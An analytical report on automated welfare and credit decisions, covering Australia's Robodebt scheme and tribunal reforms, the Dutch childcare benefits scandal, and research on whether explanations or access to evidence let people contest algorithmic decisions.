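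An outsider could not have guessed this from the lack of appeals, because the department rarely appeals. In 2022–23 the tribunal changed 1,954 welfare payment decisions at first review, and the department asked for a second review 33 times, according to Administrative Review Council figures. Accepting an individual loss is normal and often proper, but in Robodebt the department accepted hundreds of losses on the same point and never applied the rulings to anyone else. The royal commission into the scheme later found that nobody told the Secretary, the head of the department, about the adverse rulings, although the Secretary had a legal duty to take relevant tribunal decisions into account.

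### How the scheme ended

The Commonwealth Ombudsman had a chance to stop Robodebt early. By the end of 2016 the scheme had drawn public criticism, and the department paused it in January 2017 to fix problems with its rollout. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and the scheme resumed. But the Ombudsman had relied on misleading information. The royal commission found that officials had falsely told the Ombudsman's staff that the 2014 legal advice concerned a different proposal and that the department had since revised its plans for averaging.

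Averaging ended after recipients went to court. In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid helped two of them, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, sue in the Federal Court. The department cancelled Masterton's debt after she sued, which left the court with little to decide in her case. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. In November the government conceded Amato's case, and the court declared, with both sides' agreement, that the information the department had relied on could not establish a debt. Carney had reached the same conclusion 32 months earlier. The government then stopped raising debts on averages alone, cancelled the existing ones and refunded the money it had collected. Kyrou dates the formal end of the scheme to June 2020.

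A new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) in August 2022, and the commission reported the following July. It called it "disheartening" that the tribunal, the Ombudsman and two other oversight bodies had failed to hinder the scheme (reproduced in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, fully or in principle.

Compensation took longer. Katherine Prygodicz, whom the department had twice pursued for a debt of more than A$14,000, launched a class action that settled for A$112 million in 2021. The settlement did not reflect what the royal commission later uncovered, and the victims' lawyers successfully appealed. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$548.5 million, the largest class action settlement in Australian history. About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of this, an average of A$3,800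 each. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the payments are due before the end of 2026. A law exempting them from income tests received royal assent on 18 September, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

Some recipients fell into extreme debt or went without food, and some died by suicide. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is far more than the department lost in individual appeals, but much of the cost came years after officials chose to stop checking with employers.

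The royal commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager in Human Services, intentionally misled officials of the other department in 2015 while they prepared the cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a senior official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had authorised work on the proposal and later became prime minister. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

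### Five changes to the tribunal

The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024. Kyrou identifies five features of the law that created the new tribunal as responses to Robodebt.

| Change | What it responds to | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The tribunal must publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for policy | Nobody outside the case could read the 431 decisions | The President judges which decisions qualify |
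| The tribunal can require an agency to attend a first-tier hearing | The department stayed away from Carney's hearing | The department is still absent by default |
| A Guidance and Appeals Panel of senior members can rule on important issues | Members disagreed about averaging | Other members must consider its rulings but need not follow them, and few welfare cases can reach it |
| The President must notify ministers and agencies of systemic issues | The department could treat each loss as an isolated case | The agency must report its response within three months, but the response need not be a change of practice |
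| The Administrative Review Council returns, with power to investigate systemic issues | The government had defunded it in the 2015–16 budget, as Robodebt began | It can decline to investigate, and it can only recommend changes |

Kyrou argues that under this law the tribunal would have acted against Robodebt by March 2017. Carney's ruling would have reached the President, who would have sent the next similar case to the panel, and the department would have had to attend and then either appeal or comply. This seems plausible, although Kyrou runs the system he is assessing. He concedes that the department could have avoided a panel ruling by offering to settle, much as it cancelled Masterton's debt. The changes also depend on somebody appealing. They make one person's appeal more useful to others, but they don't help the woman in the example find her payslips.

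### What the changes have achieved so far

The tribunal finishes more than 65,000 cases a year. By July 2026 its President had issued two notices of systemic issues, which Kyrou (2026) describes in *Identifying and notifying systemic issues*.

The first notice, in 2024, concerned almost the same conduct that had kept Robodebt going. The tribunal had interpreted a provision on how to count income. The Department of Social Services disagreed and declined to apply the ruling to other people while an appeal was pending. Kyrou asked whether agencies should follow the tribunal's interpretation until a court overturns it. The Administrative Review Council chose not to hold an inquiry. On 23 June 2026, at least 17 months after the notice, it published general guidance for agencies on implementing the decisions of courts and tribunals.

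By then the High Court had sided with the department on the law. The department had a fair argument for waiting, because if it had applied the tribunal's reading at once, it might have had to undo many decisions later. Its position was at least public and under appeal, unlike its position on averaging. But people whose cases came up in the meantime could benefit from the tribunal's ruling only if they appealed too.

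The second notice, in September 2025, came from a member of the registry staff who saw a pattern in the tribunal's cases. The tax office was automatically using people's tax refunds to pay off alleged family benefit debts. The process took no account of hardship, even if the person had already agreed to a repayment plan. Letters about the refund did not mention any way to challenge its use, and both agencies maintained that the process involved no decision the tribunal could review. Accountants Daily's *Taxpayer's fight with the ATO highlights systemic issues with automated offsets* describes the case of a taxpayer named McNair, who got her money back but continued her application so that others would not face the same difficulties. The tribunal dismissed the application because it had no jurisdiction.

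This time the Council opened an inquiry. It was still working on its recommendations in July 2026, when it noted that a bill before parliament would deal with parts of the problem. The notice drew attention to a practice that individual appeals could not address, but ten months later it had not ended the practice.

The Administrative Review Council's broader inquiry into welfare appeals, which began in May 2025, has not yet produced findings on whether the new system works. The Council's *Social Security Inquiry* page set a deadline of 30 June 2026 for the report, but its *Meeting of ARC 29 July 2026* (2026) shows members still discussing how to finalise it. The 15 submissions to the inquiry raised concerns about delays, the quality of decisions and the difficulty people have taking part in their own reviews. National Legal Aid told the inquiry that it was too early to judge the new two-tier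 arrangement. The first figures show little change in speed. The median first review took 14 weeks in the new tribunal's first seven and a half months, compared with 15 weeks in the old tribunal's last full year.

### Was the burden of proof or automation to blame?

Robodebt automated the raising of debts and moved the work of establishing the facts from the department to the recipient. Because both changes happened at once, comparing Robodebt with the earlier practice cannot show which one caused the harm. Some critics mainly blame the second. They say the department treated its suspicions as debts unless people disproved them, and that officials with calculators could have done the same.

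An older practice called income apportionment supports this view. From the early 1990s until 2020, Centrelink spread a person's pay across more than one fortnight when it did not know which days they had worked. Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026) says that the legislation did not authorise this and that it produced a large number of unlawful debts. Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026) estimates that it affected up to 3 million people. The Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision* says that officials misread the law in good faith and that the method spared recipients paperwork. The median affected debt was A$330. Whatever the motive, Centrelink was averaging income unlawfully more than twenty years before Robodebt.

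The dispute over apportionment also raised the question of what should happen when nobody can prove the facts. According to the High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026), Matthew Chaplin worked casually at a grocery store while receiving youth allowance in 2014–15. He understated his income by reporting his net pay instead of his gross pay. His payslips showed his total hours for each Monday-to-Sunday week, but not which days he had worked. His benefit fortnights began on Thursdays, so a week's pay could belong to either of two fortnights.

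Chaplin argued that income could not count if the department did not know when he had earned it. This would have put the whole burden of proof on the department, and could have let overpaid people keep the money because their payslips lacked detail. The High Court unanimously rejected the argument in June 2026. If the department knows that someone received income but not when they earned it, it must count the income in the fortnight they received it. Chaplin's debt of A$806.16 stood, more than six and a half years after the department first sent him a notice.

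The court's rule also settles a case without complete proof, but it relies on a date that someone can usually check. If the department had applied it to the woman in the worked example, all her pay would have fallen in the 13 fortnights when she was working, and she would have owed nothing. The department would still have needed her pay dates, which an annual tax total does not contain, so it matters who has to obtain the payroll records.

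Parliament had already passed a law in December 2025 validating earlier decisions that would have been invalid only because officials had used apportionment (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). People with affected debts can apply for a payment of up to A$600 per debt, according to the Department of Social Services' *Public statement income apportionment following High Court decision* (2026).

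Other evidence shows that automation itself caused harm. Officers previously had time only for the most suspicious files. Software made it practical to pursue weak cases too, so many more people received demands. It also made mistakes harder to stop. barnoldlaw (2022) quotes a Senate inquiry on a disability pensioner with a brain injury. Her record noted that debt recovery should pause during her appeal, but staff could not override the automated process. In the tax refund cases, the software also took money regardless of hardship or existing repayment plans, whether or not the debt was correct.

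The department reversed the burden of proof before any appeal, when it treated a missing or incomplete reply as proof of the debt. At the tribunal, Carney and most of the other members who ruled on averaging expected the department to prove the debt, and they found that it had not. Recipients could therefore appeal to have the burden put back on the department, where it belonged, but they owed the money if they did nothing.

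On balance, so many of the debts were false because the burden of proof was reversed, and there were so many debts largely because the process was automated. The same software could have flagged discrepancies and requested payroll records from employers without creating any debts from averages. Economic Justice Australia, a welfare rights group, told the Senate inquiry that data matching should only ever be a starting point for an officer's investigation. *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) describes a private member's bill of September 2026 that would require transparency, human oversight and review rights for automated decisions. Human oversight would have protected the woman in the example only if the official had asked for her pay records, because an official who accepted the average as evidence would have approved the same A$2,600 debt.

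## When the rules leave no winning argument: the Dutch childcare benefits case

Robodebt recipients who reached the tribunal often won, but Dutch parents who received childcare allowance could lose even if they had acted honestly and paid nearly all of their childcare bill. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court held that such facts did not reduce what a parent owed, so cheaper appeals would not have helped these parents much.

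### An allowance paid in advance

Childcare allowance covers part of what parents pay a registered childcare centre or childminder, and the share depends on their income. The *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, describes how the scheme worked under a 2005 law. Parents applied with an estimate of their costs for the coming year. The tax authority, which ran the scheme, paid an advance to nearly everyone who applied and checked their entitlement later. Parents had to pay the rest of the bill themselves and prove it with bank statements. The authority could demand money back for the previous five years.

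Under Article 26 of the law, after such a check the parent "shall owe the entire amount of the recovery". The tax authority applied this as an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who could not prove the hours of care, or that she had paid her own contribution in full, had to repay the full allowance for the year.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000. The allowance covers €10,000 and the mother must pay €2,000, but her bank statements show that she paid only €1,500.

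| | Proportional reading | All-or-nothing reading |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare costs paid | €11,500 of €12,000 | €11,500 of €12,000 |
| Allowance she may keep | 11,500 ÷ 12,000 × €10,000 = about €9,583 | €0 |
| Repayment for one year | About €417 | €10,000 |
| Repayment if the same thing happened for five years | About €2,083 | €50,000 |

Article 26 allows both readings. It requires the parent to repay the whole amount due but does not set that amount. In 2009 the government's lawyer, the State Advocate, had advised the authority to reduce the allowance of parents who had not paid their contribution and then assess each case individually. The authority did not follow this advice. In some cases it reclaimed the full allowance, about €30,000 a year, for several years.

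The law also lacked a usable hardship clause, which would have let officials or judges reduce a debt out of proportion to the mistake. The advisory division of the Council of State (Raad van State), which comments on draft laws, had warned against passing the law without one. The Council for the Judiciary, which represents the courts' interests, pointed out that such a clause could lead to frequent appeals. Parliament adopted a narrow clause that covered only the effects of an asset test, and did not extend it until 2020. Leaving out a general clause kept adjudication costs down by removing an argument parents could have made.

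The mother in the example can prove that her child attended, that she paid €1,500 and that she meant no harm, but none of this reduces her debt. Only a record of paying the last €500 would help, and no such record exists if she never paid it. In the cost condition for appeals, her stake is €10,000 but her chance of winning is close to zero, so even a free appeal is worth almost nothing to her.

### What the algorithm did

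From 2011 a new computer system let the tax authority check applications on a larger scale. A risk model selected suspicious applications for closer scrutiny. It had learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications, and citizenship was one of its many indicators. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that this use of nationality was discriminatory and broke data protection law.

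The model influenced whom officials investigated, but the amount a parent had to repay followed from the statute and the way officials and judges read it. Officials also chose targets without the model. In 2013, after the press revealed that a criminal ring had been defrauding the benefits system, the authority set up an anti-fraud team, CAF, which worked from tips from staff. In the CAF 11 investigation of one childminding agency, the authority unlawfully stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents. The team assumed that 80 per cent of the recipients were "bad" and 20 per cent "good", but it eventually found no fraud.

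*System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) describes the anti-fraud policy as based on a risk-detection algorithm. This fairly describes how the authority selected many of its cases, but the all-or-nothing rule did more to determine the harm. If the authority had selected parents at random, the rule would have ruined a different set of families. With a proportional rule, the biased model would still have subjected people of foreign origin to more checks, which is a wrong in itself, but the mother in the example would have owed €417.

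### One parent's route through the appeals

Suppose the same mother used the agency in CAF 11. Her case is invented, but official inquiries found each of the practices she meets.

Officials stop her allowance because they suspect the agency, without examining her file. She cannot ask at a local office because the tax authority handles everything centrally and takes complaints only through a call centre. Staff there appear to have had internal instructions from 2013 not to help the parents concerned.

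She then receives a request for documents. The Ministerie van Financiën's letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), lists the practices that now count as signs of official bias in these cases. These include asking a parent for too wide a range of documents and noticing that something is missing without asking for it. A parent could therefore send a thick envelope of papers, hear nothing about the one missing statement and lose the year's allowance because of it.

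She objects, so the tax authority reviews its own decision. The parliamentary committee that investigated the affair in 2020 found that the authority took far too long to handle objections in CAF 11. Meanwhile, she has lost the allowance and may have to repay what she received in earlier years.

If the authority rejects her objection, she can go to a district court. Some parents won there, even though the authority appears to have withheld its general instructions from the files it gave the courts. The authority then appealed to the Council of State's judicial division, which has the final say on these allowances and overruled the more lenient judgments. This merits review did not help the mother, because the judges applied the same rule as the officials.

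### How the Council of State changed its position

Under Article 3:4 of the Dutch General Administrative Law Act, the harm a decision does must not be disproportionate to its purpose. The Council of State held that this general principle could not apply to reclaimed childcare allowance. It also rejected an argument based on the protection of possessions in the European Convention on Human Rights. It reasoned that an advance was not a possession, because parents could not reasonably believe they were entitled to money that nobody had yet checked. But as the Venice Commission points out, the checks often took years, and families had to live on the money in the meantime.

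The court knew how to weigh proportionality in this field. In 2014 it did so under a different article of the Convention, in a dispute about whether the authority could end someone's allowance.

On 23 October 2019 the court reversed its position in two judgments, although Article 26 had not changed. It held that the tax authority could set a partial allowance when a parent had paid part of the costs, and that it had to weigh the consequences for the parent when deciding how much to reclaim. The court explained that the many similar cases over the years had made clear how severe the consequences were. The parents who lost before 2019 therefore helped bring about the change, but most of them received nothing from it at the time. Lawyers, journalists, members of parliament and the National Ombudsman had also been pressing for change, so the number of cases may not fully explain the reversal.

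The parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented injustice*, followed in December 2020. It concluded that the tax authority, parliament and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law, and it faulted the administrative courts for upholding a harsher application of the law than the statute required. The government resigned on 15 January 2021. That November, the chairman of the court's judicial division, Bart Jan van Ettekoven, apologised to parents, saying, "We should have offered these parents better legal protection" (DutchNews.nl, *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims*).

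The Venice Commission agreed that another reading of the law had been possible all along. It suspected that district courts had not told the Council of State enough about the damage, and noted that Dutch courts published only about 5 per cent of their judgments. It recommended hardship clauses where they suit the policy, simpler complaints procedures and a channel for judges to report laws that cause systematic problems. It considered that the country's safeguards had worked in the end, but much too slowly.

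A second parliamentary inquiry, which held 40 public hearings, was harsher. The House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024) concluded that the administrative courts had known about the devastating results and ignored them. The 2019 judgments give this view some support, since the court wrote that it had seen the consequences in case after case. The inquiry also found that agencies had justified anti-fraud work by the money it would recover, which encouraged them to look for fraud where there was none. It warned that the same thing could happen again "tomorrow", and its recommendations included moving the judicial division out of the Council of State and abolishing the system of allowances.

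### How many parents were wronged?

Published figures range from a few hundred families to tens of thousands of people, mainly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 232 families | Those in the Ombudsman's 2017 report on the CAF 11 investigation |
| 25,000 to 35,000 people | Everyone the authority labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence between 2012 and 2019 |
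| About 26,000 parents | Bouwmeester's figure for recipients wrongly treated as deliberate fraudsters between 2012 and 2018 |
| 44,000 people | Those who had received compensation by June 2026 |
| More than 68,000 people | Those who came forward as victims |

The 2020 parliamentary report found that 94 per cent of the labels of intent or gross negligence were unjustified, which would be between 23,500 and 32,900 people. A label counted as unjustified if the authority had not recorded a reason, had no clear evidence or had not told the parent the grounds. Some of these people may therefore have cheated, but the authority could not show which.

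The compensation figure is higher partly because parents could qualify without ever having had the label, for instance if the authority had stopped their allowance without assessing them individually.

### Compensation and its delays

The first compensation plan covered only parents in CAF 11. In 2020 the cabinet extended compensation to other victims, expecting several thousand, according to the NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). By November 2021 about 15,000 people had received €30,000 each, and thousands more were waiting for an individual assessment. Officials had completed nearly all of these assessments by early 2026.

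Parents with larger losses can claim additional compensation. The finance ministry had more than 20,000 such claims on 1 June 2026 and expects about 26,000. It has opened new routes because the original one was so slow.

| Route | How it sets the amount | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Commissie Werkelijke Schade, the original damages committee | It assesses each parent's actual losses | It would have needed another 10 to 20 years |
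| Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel (SGH), a foundation | The parent tells her story and SGH works out a sum from fixed amounts | It completes about 300 claims a month |
| MijnHerstel, the government's online service | The parent lists her losses and receives an offer from the same fixed amounts | About 75 parents had signed a settlement by July 2026 |
| Individual calculation, open since September 2026 | The parent must show what caused each loss and how large it was | The procedure is still unclear |

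The government wants to compensate everyone by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH would have to complete at least 675 claims a month to keep that goal within reach. In July it was handling about 7,250 claims, which would take two years at its present rate even if no more arrived. Four out of five parents choose SGH, although it takes three times as long as MijnHerstel, which can make an offer within a month. Perhaps they would rather talk to someone after years of answering official forms.

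The delays have led to new litigation. When a Dutch agency misses a deadline, the person waiting can ask a court to set a new one and impose a daily penalty. In June 2026 the Council of State set this penalty at zero for late decisions on claims for additional compensation. Two district courts disagreed and kept imposing penalties, as Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken* (2026) reports. On 2 December the Council of State confirmed its position, which it explains in *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (Raad van State, 2026). About 16,000 parents were waiting, and in mid-August the agency was working on only 2,770 of their claims. The agency could not tell the court how long a claim usually takes.

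The court therefore gave the agency the statutory two weeks to decide, a deadline the court admits is unrealistic, and kept the penalty at zero until 3 June 2027. It reasoned that a penalty is meant to make an agency decide faster, and that this one certainly would not and was even counterproductive. That is plausible if the agency cannot work any faster, but a parent who wins such a case gets a deadline that nobody expects the agency to meet. The court acknowledged the tension with parents' right to effective legal protection. Parents who object to a decision on their additional losses have a little more leverage. If the agency is late in answering their objection, it gets 60 extra weeks, and after that it owes €100 a day, up to €15,000.

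Parents have also had to prove facts that only the agency could know. One woman applied for a payment meant for people wrongly labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence. The agency refused, saying its systems showed no such label, and she had no way to check. The Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (2026) describes the interim ruling of 25 November. If the agency finds no trace of a payment arrangement or a request for one, it must explain which systems it searched and how, and respond to what the parent has said. It does not have to hand over its whole debt-collection file. The agency has ten weeks to investigate and decide her case again.

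According to parliamentary questions by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, the district court in The Hague has held the State liable for harm to the children of a parent caught up in the affair. The State may face further claims from the children of other affected parents.

### When claims are easy to make

The tax authority had originally made parents bear the loss when records were missing. The compensation scheme reversed this. If officials could not show that they had asked a parent for information at least twice before cutting her allowance, they could accept her account and treat her as a victim. They could do the same if she said she had replied and they could not find the reply.

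This was a reasonable response to an authority that had issued thousands of fraud labels without recording why. But it also made a €30,000 claim easy to bring and hard to refuse. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people compensated had not been victims. The report relied on internal emails and memos and on seven sources close to the assessments. If the figure is right, the wrong payments come to at least €600 million.

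The dispute is about a database of letters. NL Times, summarising NRC, reports that officials warned from the start that many of these parents had received letters and a chance to respond. Successive state secretaries knew of the records but did not let the assessors use them. The government had assumed the records were incomplete and did not want to disbelieve parents a second time.

In February 2026 the government's audit service, the Auditdienst Rijk, published its findings on the database in *Onderzoek database met administratieve vastleggingen van verzonden brieven en ontvangen reacties* (2026). The auditors looked up 130 parents whom the scheme had compensated over missing letters or replies. They found a logged request for information for all 130 and a logged first reminder for 129, and saw no reason to doubt the entries. If these parents are typical, the database very rarely lacks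 a record of a request letter.

However, the database holds only the dates of letters, and a logged letter may never have reached the parent. The database also leaves out replies that arrived late in the process. For 124 of the 130, the scheme had paid because it could not show that officials had asked for information often enough, and the database shows that ten of them had sent some. Checking the records might therefore have strengthened some claims and weakened others.

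Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible, called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. In 2017, as the tax authority's chief legal adviser, she had written an internal memo warning of serious problems with the allowance. She argues that the log shows only that the authority sent a standard letter, and that many parents qualified for several reasons at once. The log also records many replies, so her first point understates what it contains, but her second is sound. A mother who ignored two letters may still have paid for childcare and lost a whole year's allowance under the all-or-nothing rule. Whether she was a victim depends on whether the wrong was the missing letter or the size of the debt. Nobody has reassessed the files, so the figure of 20,000 remains an insiders' estimate.

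Even so, the scheme could have favoured parents without ignoring the database. Each payment was €30,000, so a €300 check would pay for itself if it prevented one wrong payment per hundred checks. Looking up a parent in an existing database should cost much less, though someone would still have to weigh the result against her account. Robodebt officials stopped asking employers for payroll records, and the Dutch government kept its assessors from using the letter records. In both cases, officials could have obtained useful evidence more cheaply than the person affected could.

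A wrong demand for €50,000 can do more harm than a wrong payment of €30,000, because the demand can ruin a family while all taxpayers share the cost of the payment. But wrong payments also harmed the parents the scheme was meant to help. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the failure to act on the warnings delayed help for real victims. Each person wrongly accepted could then join the same queue to claim for additional losses.

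Palmen has ruled out reassessing parents or reclaiming the money, because the government promised them certainty and new checks would cause more delay. In September, Ceulemans, a member of parliament, proposed stopping all further payments unless officials first check the letter records (*Motie van het lid Ceulemans over per direct stoppen met financiële compensatie*, 2026). The government already uses those records in objections, appeals and civil cases. A parent who challenges a refusal may therefore have to answer evidence that the scheme never used against thousands of parents it accepted.

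## What a person needs to contest a decision: explanations and evidence

The Dutch parents lost because officials and judges read the law in a way that left them no defence. Where the law offers a defence, the person affected still has to find out what went wrong and prove it. Laws on automated decisions mostly address this by requiring an explanation, but someone can receive an accurate explanation and still be unable to prove the decision wrong.

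### A refused mortgage

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of Aisha, who applies for a mortgage. The bank's automated system refuses her because her debt-to-income ratio is too high, but the bank has the wrong figures.

Suppose a bank's system approves applicants whose monthly debt payments are at most 40 per cent of their income. Aisha earns €4,000 a month and pays €1,200 towards her debts, so her ratio is 30 per cent. The bank's file also lists €800 a month for a car loan that she has paid off. The system therefore counts €2,000 of payments, calculates a ratio of 50 per cent and refuses her application. When the bank tells her that her ratio was too high, it correctly describes how the system reached its result.

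Aisha now has an explanation. She can probably also complain, but if the bank responds by running the same file through the same system, it will refuse her again. The bank might also offer what researchers call recourse, advice on how to get a different result next time. It could tell her to cut her debt payments by €400 a month, which would bring the recorded total down to €1,600 and the ratio to 40 per cent. She might then spend months paying off another loan she could easily afford, and the error would still be in her file. To contest the refusal, she has to learn that the file includes the car loan and show that she has repaid it.

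Researchers disagree about how much of this "contestability" covers. In *Challenging the Machine*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) define it as the ability to challenge a decision effectively. By that definition, Aisha's refusal is contestable only if someone at the bank will look at her evidence and can change the result. Huang and Grote define it more narrowly, as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information only has to be good enough to start a review, even if the person then loses.

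*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines a decision as contestable if it differs from the one that the decision-maker's own standards would require, given the true facts. Aisha's refusal is contestable in this sense even if she never finds out about the car loan. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) uses the broadest definition, which includes the power to influence a system's future decisions. It proposes a single score that combines eight properties of a system, so strong auditing could partly make up for a poor appeals process.

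The definition by Landau and colleagues is the most useful for comparing costs because it covers everything Aisha has to do. The narrower definition is a good test of explanations because it is about what she can do with the information she receives.

### What counterfactual explanations can show

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. Software usually searches for the smallest such change, using some measure of how similar two applications are. The search doesn't require anyone to understand how the model works internally, so these explanations take little effort to produce. Several can be true of the same decision, but some are more useful to Aisha than others.

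| What the bank tells Aisha | Does it help her qualify next time? | Does it point to the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Her debt-to-income ratio is too high | A little | Only if she knows the limit and works out her own ratio |
| It would have approved her if she earned €1,000 a month more | Yes | No |
| It would have approved her if her debt payments were €400 a month lower | Yes | No, because she does not know what total the bank started from |
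| It would have approved her if her debt payments were €1,600 a month or less | Yes | Yes, because she pays only €1,200 |
| Its file includes €800 a month for a car loan | No | Yes, immediately |

Huang and Grote point out that nothing ensures Aisha will receive the counterfactual that reveals the mistake. It would be easier and more reliable for the bank to show applicants the data it holds and ask them to confirm it.

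Counterfactuals are better suited to exposing discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that she would have got an interview had she been white, she has strong grounds for a challenge. But a system might favour white men without favouring white applicants or men on average, so she would also have to check combinations of characteristics. Two yes-or-no characteristics give three changes to test, and ten give 1,023. The employer also has an incentive to choose a harmless explanation, such as that she would have got the interview with another year of experience.

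Freiesleben and colleagues make a more general argument. Suppose the bank would approve someone with debt payments of €1,600 but refuse an otherwise identical applicant who pays €1,601. If people this similar should get the same decision, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it might be the approval. The comparison proves that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's case, as most models do, and it gives the bank no reason to reverse this refusal. A system with a cut-off will also produce such pairs when it works as intended.

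They reach a similar conclusion about LIME, a method that estimates whether each input pushes the result up or down. LIME might show that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances, which seems backwards. The model's estimates are probably wrong in that case, but the decision may still be right. If the bank requires an 80 per cent chance of repayment, it will reject an applicant whether the model estimates that chance at 50 per cent or at the correct figure of 60.

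### Evidence that a decision is wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. One is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the bank trains ten models on the same data. They are equally accurate overall and differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training. Six refuse an applicant and four approve her. Whether or not she should get the loan, at least four of the ten models are wrong about her. Unless the bank has a good reason to prefer the model it used, its refusal depends partly on chance.

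This is a reason to look at her case again, but it does not show that she should have got the loan. The calculation also requires work that only the bank can do, and it assumes that the input data are correct. In Aisha's case, all ten models would use the false €2,000 figure and might all refuse her, which would make the refusal look more reliable than it is.

Proof that the input data was wrong is much stronger. If Aisha can prove what she actually paid, and the bank's model approves her on those figures, the bank can defend the refusal only by arguing that its model is unreliable.

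A person can also present facts that the model did not use, such as the teacher's letter about the former student's attendance. A student flagged by software for cheating might produce her drafts and handwritten notes. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if predictions make the best possible use of the available evidence, adding more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. But a bank rarely has a model for evidence it has not collected before, so a human has to assess it, which adds to the adjudication cost.

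Their argument assumes that decision-makers want to follow their own standards, though they acknowledge that many disputes are more hostile. Robodebt officials, for example, kept using income averaging despite hundreds of rulings against it.

### What 168 legal cases suggest

Some legal scholars consider explanations essential. Kaminski and Urban call contestation without an explanation a "meaningless endeavor", according to Metikoš and van Domselaar's *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (2025). Stewart argues in *Beyond Explanation* (2026) that evidence matters more, and distinguishes five ways a challenge can fail.

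| Failure | What the person lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | A reason | An employer rejects an application without saying why |
| Explanation without evidence | A way to check the reason | Aisha cannot see the figures behind her ratio |
| Evidence without a forum | Someone to hear the challenge | The Australian tribunal had no jurisdiction over the use of tax refunds to repay debts |
| A forum without standards | Rules on what would win | Reviewers can decide however they like |
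| Standards without a remedy | A correction after winning | A credit bureau admits an error but leaves it in the record |

Stewart collected 168 disputes about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, using legal databases, regulators' announcements, journalism and campaign groups' records. The disputes cover employment, credit and insurance, housing, health care, criminal justice, benefits and online platforms. Stewart counted a challenge as successful if it led to a judgment, court order or regulator's finding against the decision-maker, or to a settlement of at least $50,000.

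| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still open | Success rate in resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

In total, challengers with some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases, and those without it in 1 of 11. The one success without evidence came in California, where the state reversed mass lockouts from its unemployment system under public and political pressure. Six of the eight failures with evidence were claims against platforms, which American law shields from liability for much of what their users post. Like the Dutch parents, these claimants could lose on the law even if they proved their facts.

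The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Among challengers with evidence, 94 per cent succeeded whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. All four challenges made with a detailed explanation but no evidence failed.

Stewart does not claim that access to evidence caused these successes. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and strong cases are more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. Claimants may also drop a case once the evidence shows nothing wrong. In borderline cases, Stewart also recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, and no access if their claims remained general. This made vague claims, which would probably have lost anyway, more likely to end up in the group without access.

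Stewart also classified every case alone. Stewart rated 50 cases again two weeks later and gave 47 of them the same rating for access, but this cannot show whether another researcher would agree. The group without access is very small, and the study's tables are inconsistent about whether it contains 11 or 13 resolved cases. At least three of the failures in this group were claims against Uber or Lyft that seem to have ended because of arbitration clauses, which keep disputes out of court, so more evidence would not have helped.

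The study therefore cannot show how much access to evidence would help people who lack it, but it gives some reason to doubt that better explanations alone would help them much.

### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes giving people a right to test the system that decided against them. Within 30 days of the decision, they could submit up to 50 altered versions of their own data and see the resulting scores. The organisation would have to run the tests on the version of the model that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, the adjudicator would presume in the person's favour. Landau and colleagues also call for systems to be able to reproduce past decisions, because otherwise nobody can examine them later.

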